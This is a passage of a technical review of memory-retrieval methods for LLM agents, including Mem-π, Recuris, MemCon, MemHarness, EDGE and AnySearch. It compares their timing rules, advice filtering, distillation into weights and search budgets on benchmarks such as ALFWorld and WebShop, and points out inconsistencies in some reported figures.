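The untrained memory agent slightly hurt performance. Supervised training accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement over the untrained agent, while GRPO raised the average reward but not the number of tasks solved. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the trained memory agent raised the success rate from 37.6% to 41.1%, a gain of three tasks.

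### Guidance written for the task, or withheld

*Mem-π* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to decide both whether to give guidance and what it should contain. The memory model, a Qwen2.5-7B, first writes a special token that means "generate" or "abstain". After "generate", it writes a short piece of advice from its own weights instead of retrieving stored advice. Its input is the task and an observation such as the first screenshot, so it apparently decides once, before the agent acts.

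The memory model first learns to imitate hints distilled from earlier attempts. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the acting agent then attempts each task four times, once without guidance and three times with different guidance. The system compares the rewards:

$$\Delta = R_{\text{abstain}} - \text{mean}(R_{\text{generate}})$$

The "abstain" token gets an advantage of $\Delta$, and the "generate" token gets $-\Delta$. The reward for success is 1 minus a penalty for the length of the guidance, which is typically about 0.05.

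$\Delta$ keeps the size of the difference as well as its sign, unlike ProactAgent's process reward. It also leaves small penalties small, whereas GRPO's usual advantage magnifies them. If all four attempts succeed, $\Delta$ is only about 0.05, which slightly encourages abstaining.

Suppose the agent succeeds 50% of the time alone and 70% with guidance. $\Delta$ is positive whenever the unaided attempt succeeds, because the length penalty keeps the guided average below 1. About half of the groups therefore push the agent toward abstaining. But the average $\Delta$ is $0.50 - 0.65 = -0.15$, so training still pushes the agent toward guidance overall.

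Wang and colleagues, however, use only the sign of $\Delta$ to decide whether to train the wording of the guidance, and they train it only when $\Delta$ is negative. The memory model therefore learns what to write only from groups in which the unaided attempt failed and at least one guided attempt succeeded.

With GPT-5.4-mini as the acting agent, Mem-π raised success from 27.1% to 43.1% on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, and from 85.3% to 91.6% on ALFWorld. Retrieving the most similar hint instead gave 31.4% and 87.1%. When Wang and colleagues trained Mem-π with ordinary GRPO, without the guaranteed unaided attempt, it reached 38.3% and 87.1%. The comparison with an unaided attempt therefore seems to add 4.8 points on WebArena and 4.5 on ALFWorld. They did not test a fully trained version that always gives guidance, so it is unclear how much abstaining itself contributes.

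Mem-π abstained on about 71% of the easiest WebArena tasks and 13% of the hardest, which is the right pattern. The largest gain in success that Wang and colleagues report at any difficulty level is 9.7 points, which is inconsistent with an overall gain of 16.0, so one of these figures must be wrong or come from a different test.

Of 165 WebArena tasks, the agent solved 27 with Mem-π that it had failed alone, and failed seven that it had solved alone. In one of those seven, Mem-π's guidance was to avoid the column that contained the link the agent needed.

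### Retrieval tied to events

A rule can also query memory whenever the agent takes a particular kind of action. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Recuris that does this. On customer-service tasks, when the agent drafts a tool call that would change something, such as a customer's order, the software around the agent holds the call back. It adds stored skills for that tool to the context and lets the agent draft the call again. The rule needs no measure of confidence, and it supplies advice just before a step that the agent may be unable to undo.

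Recuris also keeps a list of goals and marks one as done only when a tool's reply confirms it. Between rounds of tasks, another agent studies the failures and proposes changes to the skills, the goal list or the retrieval rules. A change takes effect only if it passes tests on held-out tasks.

Yu and colleagues tested parts of the system with Doubao 2.0 Pro on the 114 shop tasks of τ²-Bench, with four attempts at each.

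| Version | Success | Required changes never attempted, per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 58.1% | 0.60 |
| All skills in the context at every turn | 65.6% | 0.42 |
| Goal list without skills | 82.0% | 0.15 |
| Recuris | 83.6% | 0.12 |

The Recuris paper attributes the system's 18-point lead over the second version to its control of when skills appear. The goal list explains the lead better, since the system reached 82.0% with the list and no skills. Adding skills at the chosen moments raised the score by only 1.5 points, with a confidence interval from −2.4 to +5.7.

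The rule may add so little because it depends on the agent drafting a call. Without Recuris, the agent made no changes in 42% of the episodes that required one. If the agent never drafts a call, the rule never retrieves anything, but the goal list still shows that something is unfinished.

Another experiment gives better support for intervening before an action. Recuris reviews each change before it takes effect, and removing this review lowered the score by 13.5 points on the airline tasks but only 0.7 on the shop tasks. A separate check on the agent's claims after the fact made no measurable difference in either domain, although it rejected 172 unsupported claims. Reviewing an action differs from querying memory, but the result fits the earlier argument that help is more useful before an irreversible step.

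Event rules suit tasks in which the important actions are rare and easy to recognise. In ALFWorld, opening a cupboard changes the state of the room, so a rule that retrieves advice for every state-changing action would do so each time the agent opens a cupboard.

### A lookup table that learns during use

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Controlled Process*, use a table instead of a model. Their controller, MemCon, describes each situation by eight coarse features, including the type of goal, the size of the store and whether the agent has just repeated an action. It then picks one of nine operations. Four retrieve different amounts, one supplies a saved plan, one searches again with a different query, two tidy the store and one does nothing. For a situation $\phi$, it picks the operation $a$ with the highest value of

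$$Q(\phi, a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\phi)}{N_a(\phi)}}$$

The first term estimates the reward that follows operation $a$. The second is an exploration bonus that favours operations MemCon has seldom chosen in the situation. $N(\phi)$ counts MemCon's visits to the situation, and $N_a(\phi)$ counts how often it chose $a$ there. After each task, MemCon updates its estimates from the result and gives later decisions more weight. With its usual discount of 0.9, a decision 20 places before the last one gets credit for only 12% of the final reward. The differences between the estimated rewards of early choices therefore become small compared with the exploration bonus, which makes it hard to learn when an early query helps.

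Across 400 tasks, MemCon searched again with a different query in 51.3% of its decisions when the agent was repeating itself and 4.3% otherwise. It did nothing in 18.9% of decisions when the store held fewer than ten entries and 1.5% when the store held at least 30. Both patterns make sense, although some of the early inactivity is probably exploration, since MemCon tries every operation in each new situation.

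In one of three agent frameworks tested on ALFWorld with GPT-4.1-mini, MemCon succeeded on 67.9% of tasks, compared with 59.7% for fixed retrieval from the same memory store. In the second framework, success stayed at 68.7%, and in the third it rose from 70.2% to 71.0%. The learned controller accounts for only 5.2 of the 8.2 points gained in the first framework, and the rest came from saved plans and a rule for tasks with two objects.

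Jiang and colleagues also let a language model control access to the same store. This version reached 63.4% and used 58,000 input tokens per task, compared with 39,000 for MemCon. The learned controller alone, which is the fair comparison, reached 64.9%, or two more tasks out of 134. For this narrow choice, the table seems to work about as well as a language model, and it avoids an extra model call for each choice.

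### What each component can see

| Component | When it can act | What it reads | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemGen's trigger | After a delimiter | The acting model's activations | A small module, plus memory vectors |
| Proactive memory agent | Before every action | The task, recent messages and its notes | At least one call to a large model per step |
| Mem-π | Apparently once, at the start | The task and first observation | One call to a 7B model |
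| Recuris's rule | When the agent drafts a change | The drafted call | A second draft |
| MemCon | At each memory decision | Eight coarse features | A table lookup |

All five leave the acting model's weights unchanged, but MemGen needs access to its activations, so it can't be used with models available only through an online interface. With that access, the trigger can use information that isn't in the model's text. Cheng and colleagues' experiments with a calculator showed that a need for a tool is often detectable in the activations even when the model then fails to call it. MemGen's module is also fast. Qwen3-8B took 20.1 seconds per ALFWorld task with it, compared with 19.8 after ordinary supervised training. But activations can't be used to tell whether an external store contains anything useful.

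The proactive memory agent wrote the notes in its memory, so it can assess whether one is relevant before interrupting, whereas an acting model has to query memory first. The memory agent's mistakes are mostly unwanted interruptions. Wu and colleagues found that it sometimes repeated information the acting model already had, presented guesses too confidently or raised concerns that led to unnecessary checks. It also delays every step, even when it doesn't interrupt.

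The other three are more likely to miss the right moment to query memory. Mem-π cannot respond when an agent gets lost halfway through a task, and Recuris's rule does nothing until the agent drafts a change. MemCon can confuse situations that share the same features. For example, an agent in ScienceWorld that waits twice for water to boil has repeated an action, so MemCon would count it as stuck.

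### The case for each side

A separate component is often the only option for a team that cannot train its acting model. It also protects what the model already knows. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on four datasets in turn, ending with programming. With ordinary supervised training, its GPQA score fell from 11.6% before any training to 2.5% at the end. With MemGen, it rose to 20.1%.

The same component can also serve several models. Wang and colleagues trained Mem-π with a Qwen agent, and it added 18.2 points to that agent's WebArena score and 16.0 to GPT-5.4-mini's. Yu and colleagues built Recuris's memory from Doubao's failures, and it raised Claude Opus 5 from 72.4% to 87.9% on the shop tasks but Qwen3.6-35B only from 78.2% to 78.5%. A memory built around one model's weaknesses therefore does not help every other model much.

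The argument for letting the acting model decide is that it has the whole history in its context and can write a query for what it needs. MemGen's trigger, by contrast, chooses only when to query, and the query is whatever text the model has written so far. Training the acting model can also teach it when to ignore a bad reply. A frozen agent gets no such training, and bad advice can spoil an attempt that would have succeeded, as happened in the seven tasks that Mem-π lost.

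None of these experiments compares a separate component with an acting model trained to query the same memory. Recuris was compared with an untrained model that had every skill in its context, and MemCon with a language model not trained for the job. The ALFWorld scores of ProactAgent and Mem-π also cannot show which approach is better, because Mem-π had a much stronger acting model.

How the component learns when to query memory may matter more than whether it is separate from the acting model. The clearest gains from better timing came from ProactAgent's paired reward and Mem-π's guaranteed attempt without memory. One method trains the acting model and the other trains a separate model, but both compare attempts with and without memory.

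## Checking what memory returns, and learning to do without it

A well-timed query can still return advice that doesn't fit, because an agent writes each memory in one situation and reads it in another, and a similarity search may miss the difference. Wu and colleagues, who built MemHarness, give an example from ALFWorld in which the task is to heat a mug and put it in the coffee machine. The retrieved memory suggests looking on the counters and in the sink, and is meant for an agent that has opened several drawers and cabinets without finding a mug. This advice is useful if drawer 5 turns out to be empty, but if there is a mug in the drawer, it sends the agent away from it.

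Two similar memories can even push the same decision in opposite directions. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, tested two hints at the first step of a task that involved an alarm clock and a desk lamp. The agent was in the middle of the room and needed to go to desk 1. Without a hint, the model gave the verb "go to" a probability of 0.835. A hint that going to desk 1 leads to the objects for the task raised this to 0.995. The other hint described the situation after that move, saying that the agent had reached desk 1 and should check that the clock was in view. It lowered the probability to 0.148, and the model now preferred to look around.

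*MemCredit* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a memory's relevance predicts its usefulness. The study restored decision points from 45 ALFWorld tasks and made 1,041 comparisons of the agent's reward with and without a particular memory. The correlation between a memory's relevance and its effect on the reward was −0.011, and 86.9% of the comparisons showed no difference. Memories were worth much more just after a failed action (0.176 on average) than at other times (0.029). These memories came from earlier in the same episode, so the figures may not apply to an experience store. Mismatches between relevance and usefulness could well be more common there, since the entries come from other tasks.

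### MemHarness: rewriting the reply before acting

MemHarness adds a check between the query and the action. Each entry in its store contains a short piece of advice and a description of the situation it came from. At any step the agent can query the store or act directly. If it queries, it gets up to three entries and compares the situations they describe with its current one. It then writes short guidance that keeps what still applies, or rejects the advice by returning an empty reply. After a rejection, the system prompts the agent to rely on its own observation and reasoning.

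If $x$ is the task, $h_t$ the recent history and $E_t$ the retrieved entries, the agent writes guidance $g_t$ and then chooses an action $a_t$:

$$g_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, h_t, E_t) \qquad\qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, h_t, g_t)$$

The same policy $\pi$ does both. The second formula omits the original entries, so they can influence the action only through the guidance. In one episode, the agent had just cooled a cup that belonged on a side table, and its memory returned advice about putting a credit card on a coffee table. The agent rewrote this as advice to put the cup on the side table.

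The store starts empty, and the agent fills it during training with lessons from its own successes and failures. An entry that the agent has retrieved in $n$ episodes, $s$ of them successful, gets the score $(s+1)/(n+2)$. The system can delete entries that score below 0.3 after at least three uses. Unlike the priority in ProactAgent's store, this score can't grow without limit.

After a short cold start, GRPO trains querying, rewriting and acting together. Nobody labels the guidance as good or bad. The reward is 10 for a successful episode and 0 for a failed one, so training also reinforces a poor rewrite if the episode succeeds.

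### A bonus for asking

MemHarness also pays a bonus of up to 0.1 for correct format, and a third of it depends on querying between one and five times per episode. An agent that never queries loses about 0.033, which is tiny compared with 10 for success. But when every rollout in a group succeeds, GRPO magnifies this loss just as it magnifies a small penalty. Suppose all eight rollouts succeed with otherwise perfect format, and only one of them never queried. The advantage of that rollout is

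$$\frac{-\tfrac{7}{8}\,d}{d\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot\tfrac{7}{8}}} \approx -2.65$$

where $d$ is the lost bonus, which cancels out. GRPO would give the same advantage to the only failure among seven successes. At a success rate of 85%, at least 27% of groups consist entirely of successes, so this can happen often late in training, when the agent is most likely to manage without memory.

During training, the agent's queries on ALFWorld fell to two or three per episode, which Wu and colleagues describe as a learned, sparse use of memory. The agent did learn to query less, but the bonus discouraged it from skipping queries entirely, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would query without a penalty for skipping them.

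### Results with memory on and off

All the versions in the table use Qwen2.5-7B. The ALFWorld figures are averages over its six types of task.

| Version | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, unseen layouts | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without memory | 76.4% | – | 66.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with raw memory | 70.1% | 76.3% | 72.6% |
| MemHarness | 85.2% | 85.9% | 75.6% |
| MemHarness, an untrained model rewrites | 77.7% | – | 71.8% |
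| MemHarness, raw advice at test time | 79.6% | 82.4% | 74.6% |
| MemHarness, memory off at test time | 83.0% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

MemHarness beat plain GRPO by 8.8 points on ALFWorld and 9.5 on WebShop. The agent trained with raw memory did worse than plain GRPO on ALFWorld, which Wu and colleagues attribute to advice that didn't match the situation. However, MemHarness and the raw-memory agent differ in more than rewriting. In the main ALFWorld and WebShop results, the raw-memory scores are identical to those of EvolveR, an earlier system by several of the same researchers.

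Giving the trained MemHarness agent raw advice is a better test of rewriting. Its success rate fell by 5.6 points on ALFWorld, but only by 1.0 on WebShop, where raw advice was slightly better than none. Rewriting by an untrained Qwen2.5-7B was no better than raw advice on either benchmark, so the agent seems to have learned something about rewriting during training.

Most surprisingly, the agent still completed 83.0% of ALFWorld tasks with memory switched off, so access to memory at test time seems to add only 2.2 points. Even that comparison is doubtful, because the paper's two ALFWorld tables have identical rows for this version, across all six task types, although one table is supposed to cover room layouts that the agent never saw in training. Wu and colleagues don't explain why the rows match.

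In both tables, the success rates with memory off fit a set of 140 tasks that includes 24 cleaning tasks, so both rows probably come from the same run. The headline result of 85.2% must come from a different sample, because no whole number of successes out of 24 gives its 97.0% on cleaning tasks. It's also unclear whether the 140 tasks test new layouts, because ALFWorld's standard set for new rooms has 134 tasks, 31 of them cleaning tasks by Guo and colleagues' count.

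The results for unseen layouts are more comparable, since they are all consistent with the same set of 140 tasks. The full system solved about 121 of them, the version without memory 118, and the version with raw advice 117. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. On this evidence, querying and rewriting at test time may help a little, but most of MemHarness's advantage comes from its trained weights.

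Wu and colleagues conclude that learning to rewrite memories improved the agent's own reasoning. This is possible, since the agent scored 83.0% without memory, well above the 76.4% they report for plain GRPO. But the GRPO baseline varies between papers. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, report 82.1% for GRPO with the same model, although they seem to average over tasks instead of task types. Averaged over types, their figure is about 81%, which would leave a gain of only two points.

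### How well the agent detects a mismatch

The agent rejected 8.7% of the memories it retrieved on ALFWorld and 56.0% on WebShop. Wu and colleagues ran two further tests to check whether the agent compares the old situation with the new one.

In one test, they replaced the description of the old situation with one from a random memory. Rejections rose to 13.3% on ALFWorld and 63.3% on WebShop, so the agent does take the description into account. But success on ALFWorld fell only from 85.2% to 84.3%, whereas removing the description entirely lowered it to 80.0%. If a good comparison were essential, a false description should do at least as much harm as none. Perhaps the false descriptions led the agent to reject more advice, which did little harm because the agent did nearly as well without advice.

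For the other test, GPT-5.1 minimally changed 1,000 situations from each benchmark so that the retrieved memory no longer applied. The example of the mug in drawer 5 comes from one of these edits. In another, GPT-5.1 raised a shirt's price from $19.99 to $59.99, above the customer's $50 limit, and the agent correctly rejected advice to complete the purchase.

| Benchmark | Situation | Advice unchanged | Advice adapted | Advice rejected |
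|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Original | 46.0% | 53.4% | 0.6% |
| ALFWorld | Edited | 37.3% | 56.3% | 6.4% |
| WebShop | Original | 0.0% | 27.9% | 72.1% |
| WebShop | Edited | 0.0% | 21.2% | 78.8% |

The edits improved the agent's decisions only slightly. On ALFWorld it still passed along 37.3% of the memories unchanged after edits meant to make them inapplicable, and it rejected only 6.4%. Some of its adaptations may have fixed the problem, and some of GPT-5.1's edits may not have made the advice wrong. On WebShop the agent had the opposite fault, rejecting 72.1% of the memories even in the original situations, where they were supposed to apply. The mug and shirt examples therefore show something the agent can do but usually doesn't.

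The agent succeeded more often in episodes where it accepted a memory than in those where it rejected one. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent judges memories well. It could also mean that the store held fewer useful memories for hard tasks, which the agent was likely to fail anyway.

Some of the benefit may come from the extra writing. In a WebShop example, the retrieved advice was to check products carefully against the customer's requirements. The agent's "rewritten" version named a specific pair of shoes on the page, so the agent had already done the checking and chosen its next click. An agent that paused to write itself guidance without any memory might benefit similarly, but the experiments didn't test this.

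### Testing advice before it reaches the agent

After comparing hints in this way, Yin and colleagues built Anchor, a system that tests each hint before storing it. After an episode, the model picks up to five important decisions, labels each as good or bad, and writes a hint for each. Anchor then returns to each decision and compares the model's action probabilities with and without the hint. It keeps the hint if the change is large enough and in the right direction, which usually means that a good action becomes more probable or a bad one less probable.

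Most of the 2,785 candidate hints barely changed the probabilities. Yin and colleagues then compared rules for storing hints, running Qwen3.5-27B with fixed weights over 402 ALFWorld attempts, apparently three for each of the 134 tasks in new rooms.

| Hints in the store | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2% |
| Every hint | 73.4% |
| Hints with a large enough effect | 74.9% |
| Hints with a large enough effect in the right direction | 96.3% |

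Filtering by the size of the effect added almost nothing, while filtering by its direction added 21 points. This fits the alarm clock example, where the harmful hint had the larger effect. The ALFWorld test uses only the first token of an action, so it doesn't distinguish taking the apple from taking the mug. It also covers each hint only in the situation the hint came from. The advice to stop searching drawers would probably pass, because it was sensible there. An agent with a filtered store therefore still needs to check whether an entry fits its current situation.

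Guo and colleagues check memories when the agent is about to use them. They trained a small statistical model on their comparisons to predict how much a memory will help, and it selects which memories enter the context. It ranked a useful memory above one that made no positive difference 74% of the time, compared with 48% for ranking by relevance alone. With memory limited to 500 tokens of context, the agent completed 86.6% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 65.7% when a keyword search chose the memories. At 750 tokens, the lead shrank to nine percentage points, since a larger budget leaves more room for useless entries. In *COUNTERMEM* (2026), a selector gives the model one stored record or none, and an evaluator then checks the resulting action.

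Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Memory*, argue that advice written at the end of a task leaves out details that a later task may need. They store successful episodes in full, and a separate trained model turns the relevant ones into a short briefing for each new task. Success rates were higher than the best competing method's by 16.2 percentage points on ALFWorld, 16.3 on WebShop and 3.9 on τ²-Bench. Much of the improvement did not depend on the added training. When Gemini 2.5 Pro served as both agent and briefing writer without further training, writing the briefing once the task was known gave 61.0% on WebShop, compared with 41.0% for SkillOS, which writes its skills in advance.

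Zhou and colleagues point out that their briefing model can serve different agents, whereas MemHarness ties the rewriting to the agent it trained. But their model writes the briefing from the task description, before the agent has opened any drawers, so the briefing can't take into account that the mug is in drawer 5. Training also compares briefings only with one another, not with an attempt made without one. Unlike Mem-π, the briefing model is therefore not directly trained to decide when to give no briefing.

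### Moving experience into the weights

If experience from earlier tasks improves the weights, the agent may no longer need to retrieve it. MemHarness seems to have some of this effect, though it wasn't designed to. Other methods use memory to find better behaviour during training and then teach the agent to behave that way without the memory.

Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, call their version EMPO². They noticed that an agent trained with GRPO on ScienceWorld could get stuck on a task such as turning on a red light bulb. It kept trying to use a bulb that wasn't in the room instead of looking for one elsewhere. In EMPO², the agent writes a tip about what went wrong after each episode, and later rollouts sometimes include up to ten relevant tips in the context.

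The system can train on such a rollout in two ways. An *on-policy* update leaves the tips in the context, so the agent learns to use them. An *off-policy* update removes them and trains the agent on the same actions as if it had never read them. Leaving out GRPO's clipping and other terms, this pushes the weights in the direction

$$A\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, x)$$

although the agent chose $a_t$ after reading both the state $s_t$ and the tips. Actions from good attempts become more probable without the tips, and actions from bad attempts less so. Some of these actions are very improbable without the tips, and training on them can make the run collapse, so the system skips tokens whose probability is below a threshold.

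In relative terms, EMPO² improved on GRPO's results by 128.6% on ScienceWorld and 11.3% on WebShop. The agent also got a reward for reaching new states, so these gains don't measure the effect of the tips alone.

#### EDGE: half the attempts with experience, half without

Xie and colleagues' EDGE checks whether an experience helps before teaching it. For each task, EDGE retrieves one experience $e$ and shows it to the agent in four of the eight rollouts. The gain is the difference between the two success rates:

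$$\Delta_e = \text{success with } e - \text{success without } e$$

If the gain is positive, GRPO uses all eight rollouts. EDGE also takes the four rollouts made without the experience and calculates the probabilities the model would have given each token if it had read the experience. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the experience towards the ones with it. This is a form of *distillation*, in which one model learns to match another's outputs, except that here both are the same model, with and without the experience. If the gain is zero or negative, EDGE discards the four rollouts made with the experience and does ordinary GRPO on the other four.

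With only four attempts on each side, the comparison is noisy. If an experience is useless and the agent succeeds half the time, the measured gain will still be positive 36% of the time. EDGE therefore keeps a running average of the gain for each experience and deletes experiences whose average falls too low, but it decides whether to distil using only the latest comparison.

Even this noisy check made a large difference. The full system reached 90.4% on ALFWorld, but only 72.3% without the check. Plain GRPO reached 82.1%, so teaching every retrieved experience was worse than having none. The system reached 83.6% without distillation and 86.7% without deleting old experiences. On WebShop, EDGE reached 82.6% and GRPO 70.1%.

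Xie and colleagues also removed the experiences at test time. EDGE kept 96.0% of its performance, EMPO² 92.3%, and SkillRL, which still relies on a skill library, 82.9%. If that 82.9% applies to SkillRL's ALFWorld score of 88.2%, the agent would drop to about 73% without its skills, well below an agent trained with plain GRPO. Training with constant access to memory can thus leave an agent worse at acting alone. In its own test on unseen layouts, MemHarness kept about 97% without any distillation, though memory may have added little there.

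#### Reflecting and trying again

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, use experience only after a poor attempt. The agent then writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries the same task again with the reflection in its context. If the second attempt $y_2$ earns a reward, training teaches the agent to produce it from the task alone:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[r_2 > 0]\,\log \pi(y_2 \mid x)\big]$$

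Reinforcement learning trains the two attempts and the reflection, and a memory keeps successful reflections for later tasks. The table shows final rewards on HotpotQA with a search tool and on two grid puzzles, FrozenLake and Sokoban, whose rules the agent had to discover.

| Model and task | Plain reinforcement learning | Full method | Without the memory | Without written reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
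| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

Most of the benefit came from reflecting and retrying, not from the memory. The memory may even have hurt Olmo's performance on Sokoban. Shi and colleagues suggest that a weaker model can store mistaken reflections early on and keep reusing them.

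#### What the weights can absorb

These methods can only teach behaviour that makes sense without the removed text. ALFWorld has a direct command for heating food in every kitchen, so an agent can learn this once and need no reminder. But if a memory records that the apple in the current kitchen is in the bin and the agent goes straight there, training on that attempt without the memory teaches it to open the bin first in every kitchen, which helps if apples are often there and hurts otherwise. EDGE's check doesn't rule this out, because a fact that holds in only one kitchen can raise success there.

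### Why the right number of queries can fall

As the weights improve, memory has fewer failures left to prevent and more successes to spoil. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability $u$ without memory. A query saves 30% of the attempts that would have failed, spoils 5% of those that would have succeeded, and costs 0.01. Its value is

$$V = 0.3\,(1-u) - 0.05\,u - 0.01$$

| Success without memory | Failures prevented | Successes spoiled | Value of the query |
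|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.150 | 0.025 | +0.115 |
| 80% | 0.060 | 0.040 | +0.010 |
| 90% | 0.030 | 0.045 | −0.025 |

The agent should stop querying once it succeeds about 83% of the time without memory, even if the memory hasn't gotten worse. SAAS tracks a similar shifting boundary between querying and answering alone in question answering.

EDGE provides direct evidence of this in interactive tasks. When Xie and colleagues kept the collection of experiences fixed, the average gain from using them was positive at first but turned negative after about 100 training steps. Adding experiences based on the agent's latest failures delayed the decline, but the collection grew to more than 650 entries and the gain became erratic. When EDGE also deleted experiences that had stopped helping, the gain stayed positive, and the collection began to shrink after about step 100 because the agent was absorbing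 old lessons faster than its failures produced new ones.

The drop in MemHarness's queries on ALFWorld may have the same cause. On WebShop, the agent kept querying often while rejecting more than half of what it retrieved, and each rejected result still required a search and a rewrite. A policy that could choose not to query might have skipped many of those queries.

Fewer queries are a good sign only if the agent is getting better at acting without memory. Testing it with memory switched off at several points in training would show whether its success rate without memory rises as it queries less.

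The right number of memory queries can also rise again when the tasks change. EDGE's agent retrieves nothing once trained, so it can't use later experience without retraining. EMPO²'s agent can work with or without tips from memory, because some of its training updates keep the tips in the context. On unfamiliar tasks, Liu and colleagues' agent improved within a few attempts by writing and reading new tips, with no change to its weights.

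## Query budgets, running costs and abstention

Halving the number of queries does not necessarily halve the resources they use. An agent normally sends its whole history to the model each time it chooses an action, so the model processes a reply from memory again at every later step. The agent also has to write the query and wait for the reply, and in systems such as ProactAgent each query uses up one of a limited number of steps.

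Suppose an agent with 3,000 tokens of context queries its memory, receives a 300-token reply and then takes 20 more steps. The call that writes the query processes the existing 3,000 tokens, and each of the 20 later steps processes the reply again, which adds 6,000 input tokens. *Caching* lowers the cost by storing the model's internal computations for text it has already processed. The costs in the table are based on the assumption that cached text is charged at a tenth of the normal price, and they leave out the few tokens the agent writes.

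| Cost, in tokens at full input price | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Extra call to write the query | 3,000 | 300 |
| Reading the reply in 20 later steps | 6,000 | 870 |
| Total for the query | 9,000 | 1,170 |
| One ordinary step | 3,000 | 300 |
| Steps the query must save to pay for itself | 3 | 4 |

With caching, the model processes the reply once at full price and rereads it 19 times for the price of 30 tokens each time. This makes the query 87% cheaper, but ordinary steps become cheaper too, so the query still has to save about as many steps to break even. Caching works only while the earlier text stays the same, so if the system deletes an old reply to make room, the model has to process everything after it again.

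If the agent makes the same query with two steps left, rereading the reply without caching adds only 600 tokens, but the query is unlikely to save four steps.

Looking up an entry in a local store takes almost no time. In tests of the memory system in *ElasticMem* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), vector search took less than 0.05% of the average time per query. By contrast, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated in *One Policy, Any Budget* that one Google search costs half a cent, as much as generating 20,000 tokens with Qwen3-4B or 100,000 with Llama-3.1-8B. A limit on the number of queries therefore suits a paid search engine, while for an experience store, shorter replies would save more.

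A good query can easily save four steps. Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, gave GPT-5 mini a store of its earlier ALFWorld episodes. On 50 new tasks, the agent averaged between 9.5 and 12.1 steps, depending on how the store was managed, compared with 21.0 without memory. Saving that many steps would justify a 300-token reply, but Reddy's agent retrieved up to five records of whole episodes, which were probably much longer.

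### A budget in the prompt

*One Policy, Any Budget* trains an agent called AnySearch to work within a search limit stated in its prompt. The agent is trained on question answering with GRPO, in two stages. Over the first 100 steps, the limit falls from five searches to one, and the system shows the agent how many searches remain. The prompt also tells the agent to consider whether it already has enough information and whether another search is worthwhile. For the next 400 steps, the agent sees only the total limit, without the remaining count or the added instructions. During this stage, the system picks limits at random, favouring those at which the agent is least accurate.

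A right answer after $k$ searches, with a limit of $B$, earns an efficiency reward of

$$\frac{B-k}{B}\left(1 - \frac{k - k_{\min}}{k_{\max} - k_{\min}}\right)$$

where $k_{\min}$ and $k_{\max}$ are the fewest and most searches in any right rollout for the same question. If all the right rollouts used the same number, the bracket equals 1. Wrong answers earn nothing. With a limit of one, a right answer earns the full efficiency reward if the agent didn't search and none if it did, so the tightest limit creates the strongest pressure to guess.

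A right answer has a weight of 0.5. The reward for saving searches has a weight of 0.3 times the share of rollouts that were right, so the pressure to save searches is weaker on hard questions. When every rollout is right, GRPO's normalisation cancels the weight on saving searches, so its size makes no difference.

On Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-step questions, AnySearch's 7B agent answered about 42% correctly with a limit of eight searches, 40% with five and 38% with three. Search-R1 reached 34% with three and levelled off at around 37%. AnySearch's accuracy fell only slightly with lower limits, although the four-point drop amounts to only about five questions.

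A larger test suggests that the efficiency reward did little harm. On about 12,600 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, with a limit of five searches per question, Qwen3-4B trained with AnySearch averaged about 1.1 searches and answered 37.5% correctly. Without the efficiency reward, the same model averaged 1.5 searches and answered 34.8% correctly. AnySearch gave a wrong answer with searches left when the other agent was right in only 41 cases. Fixing the reward's weight at 0.3 gave 35.4% accuracy with almost the same number of searches, so lowering the weight on hard questions helped.

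### Learning when to stop

In *AutoSearch*, Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026) set no limit on searches and train the agent to find the right number for each question. They first made models search a fixed number of times. Qwen2.5-14B came close to its best accuracy on Natural Questions after one search, but needed three on Bamboogle, where its accuracy fell with further searches. The 7B model peaked at two searches on Bamboogle, while the 3B model was still improving at the largest number tested. The right number therefore depends on both the question and the model.

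During training, the agent writes a provisional answer after every search. If the provisional answer first becomes correct after search $t_c$, each search up to that point earns $0.4/t_c - 0.05$, which adds up to

$$0.4 - 0.05\,t_c$$

Reaching the answer in one search earns 0.35, and reaching it in three earns 0.25. Each search after that loses 0.1. If no provisional answer is correct, each search earns 0.025, which encourages the agent to keep looking. The agent gets another reward for searches that bring the provisional answer closer to the right one.

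With Qwen2.5-3B, this agent averaged 1.36 searches per question and 44.3% accuracy over six question sets. Without the efficiency reward, it averaged 3.28 searches and 43.3% accuracy, so more than half of those searches were unnecessary. Keeping the efficiency reward but removing the reward for better provisional answers made the agent search less, but its F1 score on HotpotQA fell from 50.5 to 43.2, so reducing searches without making answers worse depended on rewarding useful searches as well as penalising extra ones.

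AutoSearch trains agents to decide when to stop searching, but not whether to search at all. It tests provisional answers only after a search, so it can't detect whether the model could have answered without one. Both its agents averaged between 1.03 and 1.09 searches per question on the three single-fact datasets, so they searched at least once for nearly every question. A lucky guess can also make a useful search look redundant, as in HiPRAG's test.

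### Limiting the length of the reply

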